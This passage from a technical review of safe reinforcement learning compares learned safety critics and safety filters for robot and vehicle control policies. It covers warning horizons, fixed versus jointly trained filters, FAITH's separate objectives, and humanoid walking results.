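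| Measure | Safety critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | Safety critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before failure | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |
| Missed failures | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |

At 50 steps per second, the critic warned of failures on flat ground about 0.6 seconds ahead, compared with 0.24 seconds for SafeFall. Its extra false alarms may make the filter intervene unnecessarily, and because it misses some failures, it can't guarantee safety. Policies trained with either predictor as the safety critic had similar success under action noise, but those trained with the new one did better under pushes.

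A longer horizon helps only up to a point. At 50 steps, the critic became harder to train and too cautious on unfamiliar ground, which lowered returns and sometimes the success rate. Ju and colleagues recommend 25 steps (half a second) but list 5 in their settings, so it isn't clear which horizon produced the main results.

They also tested a critic that takes only the state as input and relies on a simulator to predict the next one. It performed better under very frequent action noise but worse under pushes, because the simulator didn't account for the altered conditions. In one run, the predicted safety score dropped sharply while the actual score stayed close to 1, and the filter made unnecessary corrections.

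These experiments support combining an early-warning critic with a filter. They provide less evidence about joint training, because the main comparison doesn't separate the effects of the anticipation loss and the better critic, and doesn't include a critic that stays fixed while the policy learns.

### Keeping the reward out of the filter

The most direct protection is to finish training the filter before the policy starts learning. *Turning Safety into Competence* first trains a safety critic and a fallback policy, then uses the resulting filter while the main policy trains and in matches. The filter takes a fixed number of gradient steps to search for a nearby action that the critic accepts. If it finds none, it uses the fallback policy.

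A policy can be trained end to end even when the filter is fixed. In *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained policies through fixed CBF layers on systems with up to 1,200 state variables (earlier methods of this kind typically handled at most 16) and 400 action components. To save computation, they replaced the matrix inverse in implicit differentiation with the identity matrix.

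The resulting gradient is biased, but the bias can help. For one constraint with a unit normal, the approximation halves the normal component of the gradient relative to the tangential component. In the half-space trap, the policy would therefore receive a signal pointing inwards, where the exact Jacobian gives zero. If the best action lay outside the safe set, the same signal would push the raw action further out.

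*FAITH* trains the filter and the policy during the same run but gives them separate objectives. A safety critic $Q_h$ estimates the worst future violation, with positive values meaning harm. The filter is a network that minimises

$$\|\bar a-a\|^2 + \lambda\max\big(0,\ Q_h(s,\bar a)+\delta\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a margin. PPO then updates the policy using only the task reward, with the filter held fixed during each update. If no action meets the safety condition, the same loss favours the action with the least predicted harm, so the method needs no separate recovery controller.

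One experiment tested joint training directly in a simulated task where a car drives along a circle between walls. The average results over three runs were as follows:

| Training | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and policy together | 19.2 | 100% |
| New policy behind the finished, fixed filter | 18.5 | 100% |
| Policy not trained through the filter | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| Together, with a quarter of the maximum $\lambda$ | 19.0 | 95.3% |

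Training the policy behind a filter mattered far more than training both at once. The small gap between the first two rows is within the variation between runs. The last row shows that separating the reward from the filter isn't enough, because the filter's own loss also rewards small corrections. If the weight on safety is too low, the filter lets too many unsafe actions through. On a simpler task, keeping a point between two limits, the same reduction in $\lambda$ lowered the share of safe episodes from 100 per cent to almost zero.

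The method also worked on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. With the learned filter, the robot stayed safe in 99.95 per cent of episodes and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered policy's return, while the unfiltered policy was safe in 80 per cent. A hand-designed CBF filter reached the same safety rate with a lower return. Under strong pushes, the new method was safe in 85.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 84.5 per cent for the best CBF filter, but its return was lower because the robot sometimes fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. The learned filter has no formal safety guarantee, since its critic is an approximation and the weight $\lambda$ is finite.
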